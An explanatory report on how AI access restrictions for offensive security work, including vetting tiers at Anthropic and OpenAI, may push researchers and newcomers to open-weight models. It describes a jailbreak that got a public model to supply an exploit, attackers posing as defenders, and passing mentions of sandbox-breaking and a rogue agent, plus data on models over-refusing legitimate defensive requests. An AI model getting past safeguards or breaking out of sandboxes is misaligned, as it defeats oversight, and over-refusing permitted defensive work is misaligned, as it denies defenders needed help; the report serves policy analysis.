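# Will access restrictions on frontier AI models move security research and new hackers to open-weight models?

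## Security research, its newcomers and the models now restricted

Security research is the search for flaws in software and hardware, usually so that someone can fix them before criminals exploit them. Professionals do much of it, as do students and amateurs. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), began to block most offensive security work on their public models and allow it only for users they had vetted. Critics say the blocks push researchers and beginners towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without permission. Supporters say the blocks give defenders a head start and keep powerful tools under supervision. A bug from late 2025 illustrates most of the jargon used in this debate.

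### A bug found, proved, reported and fixed

React is a free toolkit, originally from Meta, for building web pages. In November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a vulnerability, or security flaw, in React Server Components, the part of React that runs on a website's own server. An attacker without a password could send the server a specially built message that made it run commands of the attacker's choice. The public register of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-55182, and its nickname is React2Shell.

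In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) gave the React flaw's severity as 10.0, the top of the usual scale. Davidson told Meta about it privately on 29 November, and the React developers announced it and released a patch to fix it on 3 December. Researchers call this responsible or coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public learns of the flaw once a patch is available.

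A patch protects only the people who install it, and they may want proof that it works. To get that proof they need an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows the flaw is real, for instance by making the server print its own system details. Someone else's proof of concept began to circulate about 30 hours after the announcement, and Davidson then published another. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), the security company's running account of the affair, reports that a ready-made module also appeared for Metasploit, a toolkit popular with professional testers. By the morning of 5 December, about two days after the announcement, the US government's cybersecurity agency had added React2Shell to its list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

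Several kinds of legitimate work need the same exploit. In a penetration test, a company hires outsiders to break into its systems within agreed limits. A tester in December 2025 would have run the exploit against the client's servers and reported which ones were vulnerable. A red team imitates a real adversary through a whole attack, partly to see whether the defenders notice. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw under the company's rules, and companies often require proof that the flaw is exploitable before they pay. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, players break into practice systems to find hidden strings of text. An organiser could create a challenge by hiding a string on a practice server that runs an unpatched copy of React.

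### Why an honest request and a criminal one look alike

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a demonstration that uses this bug, CVE-2025-55182. When asked for a proof of concept with the exploit, the default GPT-5.5 either returns a notice that the system has flagged the chat, or declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that checks version numbers. For a vetted user, the same model writes a vulnerable practice server, the exploit and the instructions. When then asked to try the exploit on a live web address, the version for vetted users also declines, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group under stricter checks, goes ahead.

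The first request could come from an administrator checking last night's patch, a student curious about a famous bug, or a criminal with a list of shops that have not updated. The follow-up names a target, but the model cannot verify that the owner of that address has agreed to the test. Requests like these, which can serve defense or attack, are usually called dual use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even plainer example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could precede a patch or a break-in. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so it makes sense to check the user.

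An Anthropic help page divided the uses its safeguards blocked into "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, and "high risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive tools. An ordinary application for looser safeguards could not unlock the prohibited category. The debate is mainly about the dual-use category, which includes nearly all offensive security research. Hardly anyone in it argues that models should write ransomware on request.

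How much a refusal hinders an attacker also depends on the bug. When OpenAI published its demonstration in May 2026, working exploits for React2Shell had been public for five months, so an attacker who was refused could find one with little more than a web search. A refusal could matter a great deal if nobody has yet reported the flaw, or if it became public only an hour ago.

### Who does this work, and how people come to it

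Working researchers include staff at security firms and software makers, consultants who run penetration tests, academics, independent bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source code. The newcomers, whom the industry calls the talent pipeline, are school pupils, university students, hobbyists, people seeking their first bounty, and junior employees who still learn most of the job from colleagues and in their own time. The groups overlap, since a bounty programme will pay for a report whether a teenager or a veteran submits it.

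Much of the learning happens outside formal courses because the skill is practical. Robert Wasinger, a researcher at Arizona State University, says that a learner needs "to see a system fail in real time", understand why, and then learn to defend it. CTF players and bug bounty hunters need no diploma, so people can learn this way without being admitted to an institution.

ASU News' *Teaching the world to hack (for good)* describes a free training room that the university ran in August 2025 at DEF CON, the large hacking conference in Las Vegas. An estimated 2,500 people visited over three days, including students, hobbyists and people already working in the industry. Student researchers gave talks on the command line and on buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold. Visitors then practised on pwn.college, the university's online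 platform, and solved more than 1,300 exercises, so many of them must have solved none. Veterans on a panel recommended CTFs as one of the most effective ways into the field. This is a university's report on its own event, and people who travel to Las Vegas for a hacking conference are not average beginners. It still gives a fair picture of the mix of people and of the method, which is to break something on purpose and find out why it broke.

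The same article repeats industry estimates of 3.5 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide, about 750,000 of them in the United States. Those figures cover the whole field, from compliance to network monitoring, but they help explain why people in the industry worry about anything that might discourage beginners.

When a company asks for proof that security work is legitimate, a professional can point to an employer, a client's written permission or a record of published findings. A hobbyist who is just starting may have none of these, and the exercises beginners do look like attacks when taken out of context. Individuals could still apply for one of the three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in October 2026.

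### Closed models, open-weight models and two kinds of safeguard

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers on its own servers or a partner's. Users send requests over the internet and get answers, so the developer can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. The Claude models from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI discussed in this report are closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot watch what they do with it or take it back. The Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI are a well-known example. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most students own, so many people rent hardware or use a hosting company,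 which may impose its own rules.

Developers use two main methods to stop a model from helping with hacking. One is the trained refusal. The developer rewards the model during training for declining certain requests, and this behavior becomes part of the weights. The other is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the conversation and interrupts when it detects something suspicious. In OpenAI's React2Shell demonstration, the notice about a flagged chat comes from a classifier, while the offer of a version scanner comes from the model's own training.

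According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic tunes its classifiers to block requests that are plainly harmful, requests that are ambiguous, and some that are probably innocent. It blocks this last group, which it calls a safety margin, so that the classifiers miss fewer real attacks. False blocks, or refusals of legitimate requests, are therefore partly a design choice, and the company acknowledges that they frustrate users.

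A classifier runs on the developer's servers, so it is not included when someone downloads a model. Even if the developer publishes the classifier, the user can leave it out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user with some skill can weaken them by training the model further. Developers of closed models can also loosen the rules for approved users, either by switching off classifiers or by training a more permissive version. OpenAI trained a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and said that it intended the first preview to refuse less than the ordinary GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

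### How the restrictions arose, February to June 2026

OpenAI moved first, introducing Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. The programme gives users who verify their identity fewer restrictions on security work. In the announcement, OpenAI predicted that many models capable of hacking, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders early.

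Anthropic took the larger step on 7 April, when it announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it would not release it to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described the tests behind that decision in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. One test used vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and Mozilla had since patched. The team had both models try to turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. The model could presumably do the same for an untrained criminal or a curious student.

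Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were less concerned about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks. Nobody had trained it specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general progress in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at writing patches. This suggests that a developer cannot easily keep one ability and drop the other.

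Anthropic instead offered the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, and wanted defenders to use the preparation window before then to find and fix what vulnerabilities they could.

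Outsiders had little evidence with which to check Anthropic's case. More than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities the company had found were still unpatched, so it could not describe them. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had given no false-alarm rate. They thought it sensible to let the largest software vendors patch first, but argued that some 50 organisations could not substitute for the whole research community. They asked for funded access for academics and for specialists in neglected areas such as medical devices and industrial controls.

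Anthropic extended the new safeguards to ordinary Claude users later in April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block high-risk security requests. Opus 4.6 had no such blocks. Professionals whose work the blocks disrupted could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI widened its own scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. On 14 April it gave the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models do to checking who uses them. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May.

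By early June Anthropic had extended Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. On 9 June it released two products built on a single model with the same underlying technology: Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5, for the public, with classifiers in place. When the classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate security work would be sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the switch happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure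 is an average across all users, so it is little help in estimating how often security researchers were switched.

### Working researchers and beginners

Access restrictions could send working researchers and newcomers to open-weight models in different ways, so the two groups call for different evidence. A working researcher already has tools and habits, so a switch leaves traces, such as a cancelled subscription, a new entry in a list of methods, or a complaint on a forum. It is hard to distinguish displacement, a switch caused by the restrictions, from a switch made for price or privacy. The switch may also be partial. A penetration tester might keep Claude for reports and ordinary code, and use an open-weight model only for the exploits that Claude refuses to write.

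A fifteen-year-old who installs an open-weight model for a first CTF isn't switching from another model, and the choice won't appear in any survey of professionals. For beginners, the relevant facts are which model they try first, whether it refuses them, and what they do next. Beginners and professionals could easily end up using different models. Professionals might stay with closed models because their employers get them approved for access, while newcomers learn on open-weight ones. Alternatively, professionals might leave closed models because their exploit work is blocked, while most beginners hardly notice the filters because their early exercises are often simple and old.

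## How gated access works and whom it leaves out

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Fable is the public version and has the stricter safeguards, as with the first pair in June. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists penetration testing and exploit generation among the tasks that Fable's classifiers block. Claude Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cyber requests in Fable's place.

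Anthropic says the checks apply to everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, as well as the user's own words. A student who asks Fable to tidy a folder of contest notes could therefore trigger a block because one note contains exploit code. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 hand over blocked requests in the same way, and the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may trigger the same block, since the original request is still in the conversation. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

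Ordinary defensive programming remains open to everyone. Anthropic lists secure code review, patching known flaws and looking for vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the permitted uses. Yet Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". Both descriptions can be true. For example, a developer who asks Fable to check a web shop's code for flaws should get an answer, but the safeguards are likely to block a follow-up request for code that exploits one of them.

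### The June export controls and the change in block rates

Anthropic has changed how much Fable blocks at least twice since the launch, the first time after the US government intervened. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. Within days of the launch on 9 June, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide.

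Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to its Mythos models. The government first allowed some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 19 days, and Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to the company, the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Vetted users had lost access too, because Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 as well as Fable, and partners outside the United States waited longer to regain it than the American infrastructure operators.

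The second change, by contrast, reduced blocking. Pogorelec reports that in early tests across the Claude app and two related products, Anthropic recorded about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were on harmless requests.

That is a real improvement, but we can't tell from the figure how many false blocks remain. It also isn't a comparison between Fable 5.2 and the original Fable 5, so part of the fall may only undo July's tightening. Programmers whose debugging sessions used to trip the filter will probably notice the difference, but penetration testers may not, because the classifiers still block penetration testing on purpose.

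### Anthropic's three tiers

People whose work the classifiers block can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October Anthropic merged the original programme, which had covered only Opus and Sonnet models, with Project Glasswing (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos, so an independent researcher can now apply to use a model that in April only Anthropic's chosen partners could use. Anthropic sets the following terms.

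| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, vulnerability triage and validation | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, offensive tools, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
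| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

(API here means direct access for software, which customers pay for by use.)

Individuals cannot go beyond the Defense tier. That tier includes "validation", which means confirming that a suspected flaw is real, usually with a proof-of-concept exploit, but exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier. Anthropic does not specify where validation ends and exploit development begins, so in practice a Defense user will discover the boundary when a classifier blocks something.

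An individual applicant needs a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driver's licence, and a phone with a camera, since Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. The applicant must also describe the security work and accept the terms. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number, and attest to its security controls. For the Defense tier, the required controls are currently multi-factor login and access keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. The Red Team tier already requires phishing-resistant login, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks.

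It is less clear how experienced an individual must be. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal describes the Defense tier as open to researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities". Anthropic names individual researchers and bug bounty hunters without setting that condition, but it also says the programme is for "verified security professionals" and suggests public bounty profiles as evidence. A hobbyist with an empty profile can apply, and can reapply seven days after a refusal.

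Anthropic described the earlier version of the programme as free, but people on the free Claude plan cannot get access. On Pro, an individual subscription, members can use Mythos only by paying for extra usage credits. Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable together.

Members also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps their data to monitor for misuse, and by default its rules require human review of conversations that automated checks flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work. An independent researcher who uses the programme to work on an unreported flaw leaves details of that flaw with Anthropic.

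Anthropic says it may turn an organisation down for reasons that include the legal environment where the organisation operates, the risk that somebody diverts the capability or compels access to it, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized application, but existing Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for current models.

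Approved members face fewer blocks, but Anthropic warns them to expect some refusals of permitted work, and it bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that customers could also use the model without joining, through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws. Pogorelec notes that Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 there. This suits a company that wants its own software checked, but it is not much use to someone who wants to learn how an attack works.

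### OpenAI's levels, and why the model matters as much as the tier

OpenAI has reorganised Trusted Access for Cyber since it published its React2Shell demonstration in May. In that demonstration, responses at the three access levels differed most on the request to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a workflow to look for the vulnerable component on the target, try the exploit and record the output of any machine it broke into, though it had checked the workflow only against the practice server. The version for vetted users instead offered to help identify outdated packages.

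SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to 10 August. Daybreak is OpenAI's range of security products. Blue resembles the middle level of the May scheme and covers almost the same tasks, including vulnerability triage, malware analysis and checking that patches work. Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and only business and enterprise organisations can apply for it.

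In May, vetted users got looser safeguards on OpenAI's newest general model. That is no longer true for Blue. Under OpenAI's current rules, the effect of approval depends on the model.

| Model | Not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
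| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue member who asks GPT-6.2 Astra for a React2Shell exploit therefore faces the same safeguards as someone who never applied. Members benefit from being vetted only when they use GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or an older model. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. For now, Anthropic gives individuals its strongest security model but restricts what they can do with it, while OpenAI doesn't offer them looser safeguards on its strongest models.

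GPT-6 Cyber, which came out on 5 November, is even harder to get. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and confirming exploitable vulnerabilities within limits the researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a small number of approved customers will have it at first, because of concern about what it could do for attackers. Red members need separate approval to use the model.

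Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI acknowledges that a few hold Red as an exception. Before starting the identity check, an applicant must have a paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is signing in). A passkey on a phone does not count. OpenAI gives no fixed time for a decision. A member who no longer has a qualifying key can lose access and has to verify again. OpenAI also removed some individuals from Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to reapply without promising to readmit them.

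Even approved applicants may see no change at first, because Daybreak is off by default and users have to turn it on for their requests. Some complaints about refusals after approval may arise simply because users hadn't turned it on.

### Ages, countries and enrolment

OpenAI requires individual applicants to Daybreak to be at least 18 and rejects anyone whose identity check shows a lower age. Anthropic sets no separate minimum age in the rules for its programme. The company's *Usage Policy* leaves age limits to its terms of service, which in 2025 required users of its consumer apps to be 18 or over.

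Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme rules include a list of eligible countries that an applicant could check before buying a subscription or a security key. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region but does not list the regions. Anthropic has a general policy on supported regions and also considers the legal environment of each organisation that applies.

The rules also give no figures for enrolment or refusals. The nearest figure is from April, when OpenAI planned for thousands of individual members under the older rules. Outsiders can work out from the current rules who is ineligible, but not how many eligible people are refused or never apply.

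### Four applicants

OpenAI will reject a 16-year-old CTF player's application on age alone, and under its 2025 terms Anthropic would not accept the player as a customer at all. An adult who has been approved can't share access with the player, because individual access at Anthropic covers only the person who applied. The player can still use ordinary ChatGPT to have a concept explained or a script corrected. But a challenge built on a known flaw requires a working exploit, and in OpenAI's own demonstration the default model instead offered a version scanner, which is useful to an administrator but not in the contest.

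Neither company's rules on who may apply treat a contest server as safer than a real one. The Usage Policy permits security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but it forbids jailbreaking without permission. Anthropic adds that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation. A teenager who keeps rewording a blocked request until something gets through may have trouble telling whether this counts as permitted research or forbidden jailbreaking.

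A university class can get access more easily if someone applies in advance. Anthropic treats universities as organisations, so an account owner could apply for the Defense tier on behalf of everyone, with no default limit on the number of users. On a Team plan, every user would get access automatically. Students could then analyse malware or confirm that a flaw on the university's own practice server is real, provided Anthropic accepts coursework as security work. It lists security teams, employees and researchers among the tier's intended users but does not mention students.

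Students in a software exploitation course usually write an exploit, for which the class would need the Red Team tier, but that tier's requirements don't suit a class. Anthropic asks an in-house red team for evidence such as a security certificate or a long-running bounty programme, and for proof of the testers' skill. It also requires background checks and company-controlled devices, which rules out students working on their own laptops. Even if the university's security office qualified, it could not add the class, because only members of the team named in the application may use the access. A course of 120 students would also exceed the 75-seat limit.

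A university administrator could apply to OpenAI for Blue, and in May OpenAI named security education among the activities its looser safeguards were meant to support. Students would get those looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. That may be good enough for a course built around old, well-known bugs.

Anthropic designed the individual route for people like the independent bounty hunter abroad. If she lives in a country where both companies offer their programmes, she can apply by paying for a Claude plan, showing a passport and describing her work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Bounty research she does for herself counts as internal use, so she needs no further permission as long as she follows each bounty programme's rules. She can use Mythos to help sort through possible flaws and confirm which are real.

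At the end of the job, she may find that Mythos confirms a flaw but will not produce the exploit that earns the bounty. Ten years of published findings would not change this, because the Red Team tier is closed to individuals. At OpenAI, she would need a hardware key as well as the subscription, and her Blue membership would loosen the safeguards only on its less capable models. She could finish the exploit by hand, as bounty hunters did before these models existed, or use an open-weight model for that step.

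If a company hires her directly to test its systems, Anthropic counts the work as external use and requires separate approval.

That requirement affects the three-person testing firm most, because all of its business is client work. The firm is eligible for the Red Team tier on an Enterprise or API account. Anthropic accepts any one of several proofs in the firm's own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public register of vulnerabilities. A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. It must also have at least two testers with offensive security certificates, which could mean every tester at a three-person firm if one person runs the office.

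Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that high demand is slowing reviews. The firm can have Defense access in the meantime if it qualifies. Once approved for internal use, the firm must apply again to offer a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and clients see only finished reports that the staff have reviewed. This second approval takes about another week, and each further service needs its own application. If the firm uses its access for a client before this approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. A firm that starts the process today could be testing for clients with Mythos in January if its paperwork is in order. A firm founded this summer without an accreditation or a credited vulnerability would have to wait until next year for its registration to be old enough.

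OpenAI's rules are harder to interpret for such firms. OpenAI lets members test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, which a penetration tester gets from a client. But it bars members from using Daybreak for customers, and directs anyone with external work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. A tester who runs Daybreak in-house and sends the client a written report might satisfy the first rule but break the second. A three-person firm would be wise to get an answer in writing before it signs a contract that depends on the model.

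## The view that restrictions drive hackers to open-weight models

People who are excluded from the verification programmes, or would rather not apply, can download an open-weight model instead. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, thinks current policy is pushing law-abiding specialists to do so. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article on AI refusals, reports that he means Chinese models, especially the GLM family from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI).

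The full argument behind that remark has five premises: filters cannot distinguish research from attacks; vetting favours people with employers, papers and a track record; open-weight models are good enough to do the work instead; people keep using the tools they learn on; and the move to open-weight models makes security worse. Critics differ in which premises they supply and in the outcome they want. Clement Delangue, co-founder of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Andrew Ng, who teaches and writes about AI, both welcome open-weight models. Joshua Saxe, a security practitioner who has written the most detailed version of the argument, considers dependence on Chinese open-weight models a serious danger.

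### Whether filters can tell research from attack

A defender who studies an attack has to use the attacker's vocabulary. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how models respond to this, using 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3 per cent for malware analysis and 43.8 per cent for hardening a system against attack, but zero for reading logs.

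The models refused 21.8 per cent of students' requests that mentioned permission or the contest, against 11.6 per cent of their other requests. Students may have mentioned permission mostly when they were asking for something risky, so the team also reworded refused requests to leave out that context. Refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent, although some of the refused requests might also have succeeded if sent again unchanged.

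The team also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Offensive terms and claims of permission alone predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted them well. The models had apparently learned to refuse any request close in meaning to an attack, which includes much defensive work.

These models are old and predate Anthropic's classifiers. Developers also have good reason to distrust a user's stated purpose. In recent breaches, attackers tricked models by posing as defenders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, said, also in AsiaOne, that American labs should keep their safeguards but replace uniform refusal with controlled access for particular users. The fall in blocks with Fable 5.2 suggests that filters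 can also improve.

Critics can accept all of this and still hold the premise, because a tester and a criminal may send identical requests. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, argued during the June export controls that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, described a practical problem for researchers, who can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. InternetUA adds that even verified users complain of getting a full answer one day and a refusal of the same request on another. Identity checks can supply the context that a request lacks, but they help only people who pass them.

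### Who can pass the vetting

In *Programming used to be free*, the self-taught programmer purplesyringa describes learning to program as a child with no money and no documents to submit for a student plan. At that age, even a one-dollar price for a tool would have made learning impossible. The essay is about programming with AI in general, but the news of Mythos prompted it.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that frontier models should reach junior engineers, open-source enthusiasts, DEF CON attendees and graduate students. He notes that earlier graduate students and their professors did the foundational work on fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until it breaks) and on generating exploits automatically. An access scheme that required a record of findings would presumably have excluded some of these people before they had found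 anything. Delangue wrote on X that all defenders need more powerful models, "not just a few selected ones".

But vetting can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) includes an account of a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. According to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a post by the technology vendor WWT, some applicants report approval within one business day. Anthropic has also shortened its target for deciding on Defense tier applications, which was seven business days in October. Much of the criticism dates from June and July, before independent researchers could apply to use Mythos.

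Faster reviews don't help minors or individuals who write exploits, because both are still ineligible. They may also help established applicants most, because Anthropic says reviews go faster with evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or certification directory. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The premise is therefore strong for teenagers and independent exploit writers, but much weaker for an adult bounty hunter who mainly needs to confirm flaws.

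### Whether open-weight models can do the work

A weaker open-weight model can attract people whose requests the best model refuses. David Slater of Armadin, a company that builds security tools on frontier models, said on a CyberScoop podcast that he compares models on "willingness" to do offensive work as well as on intelligence and endurance. He thinks GLM-5.2 narrowed the gap on all three.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run. Andrew Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, concluded that open-weight models had "almost caught up". *The safety penalty* (2026), from Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues that refusals used to be worth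 accepting for a much more capable model, but that defenders now put up with them for little or no advantage.

The model is also only one part of a hacking system. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes Mythos's results to a combination of factors, including computing power, tools for probing code and some freedom to act without supervision. It suggests that experts could get similar results more cheaply by building a system around a smaller model. This is a conjecture, and Hugging Face has an interest in open models.

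Whether an open-weight model is "good enough" depends heavily on the task. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, with the larger gap on long operations. A model that can solve a contest exercise may still fail to complete a complex exploit. Hardware is another obstacle. Saxe notes that GLM-5.2 can run on eight H200 data-centre chips, and purplesyringa says even the simplest coding agent needs more hardware than the average person has.

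The supply of powerful open-weight models may also become less reliable. Z.ai set up its own access tiers for the successor model, GLM-5.3, and gave only selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) noted in July that American officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies while Beijing was reportedly considering export limits. Uren suspects the run of powerful open-weight releases is ending.

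Weights that are already public will stay available, though. Cisco Talos lists hosting companies that run customers' own models without adding refusals, but warns that dedicated capacity is often scarce and that shared machines may reintroduce filters. A security firm can probably work around these limits, but a teenager without money will find it harder. So the people vetting shuts out most completely are often the least able to run a large open-weight model instead.

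### Whether people keep the tools they learn on

This premise has the least evidence behind it. Saxe assumes something like it when he warns American labs against giving up their share of the open-weight market, since losing share matters less if users return easily. Z.ai also seems to think early use matters. Its director of product, Zixuan Li, told the newsletter ChinaTalk, in a remark Uren quotes, that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". Neither statement is a measurement of habits. GLM-5.2 came out only in June 2026, so nobody has had time to follow people who learned on it into their careers.

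purplesyringa's own history is a counterexample. The child who began with the old programming environment QBasic moved on to PHP and then C++, and later found one popular code editor easy to replace. purplesyringa also remarks that opinion on the best AI model changes every month. A learner who can change models by editing a setting has little reason to stay loyal to the first one.

The better reply is that people change their setups less often than their models. A team that has bought servers, connected its tools to them and trained its staff may see no reason to dismantle everything when Anthropic relaxes a filter. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit company Crowdfense, says his colleagues look for vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves the company. This preference for privacy would survive any change to the filters, but it would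 also have existed without them. It also concerns professionals, so it is weak evidence of what beginners will use in five years.

### Whether security suffers, and Saxe's alternative

Ng and Hugging Face complain that defenders can meet a refusal with no substitute ready, but they do not think a move to open-weight models is bad for security in itself. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after a commercial model had refused, and Ng pointed out that this kept the sensitive logs on the company's own machines. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage".

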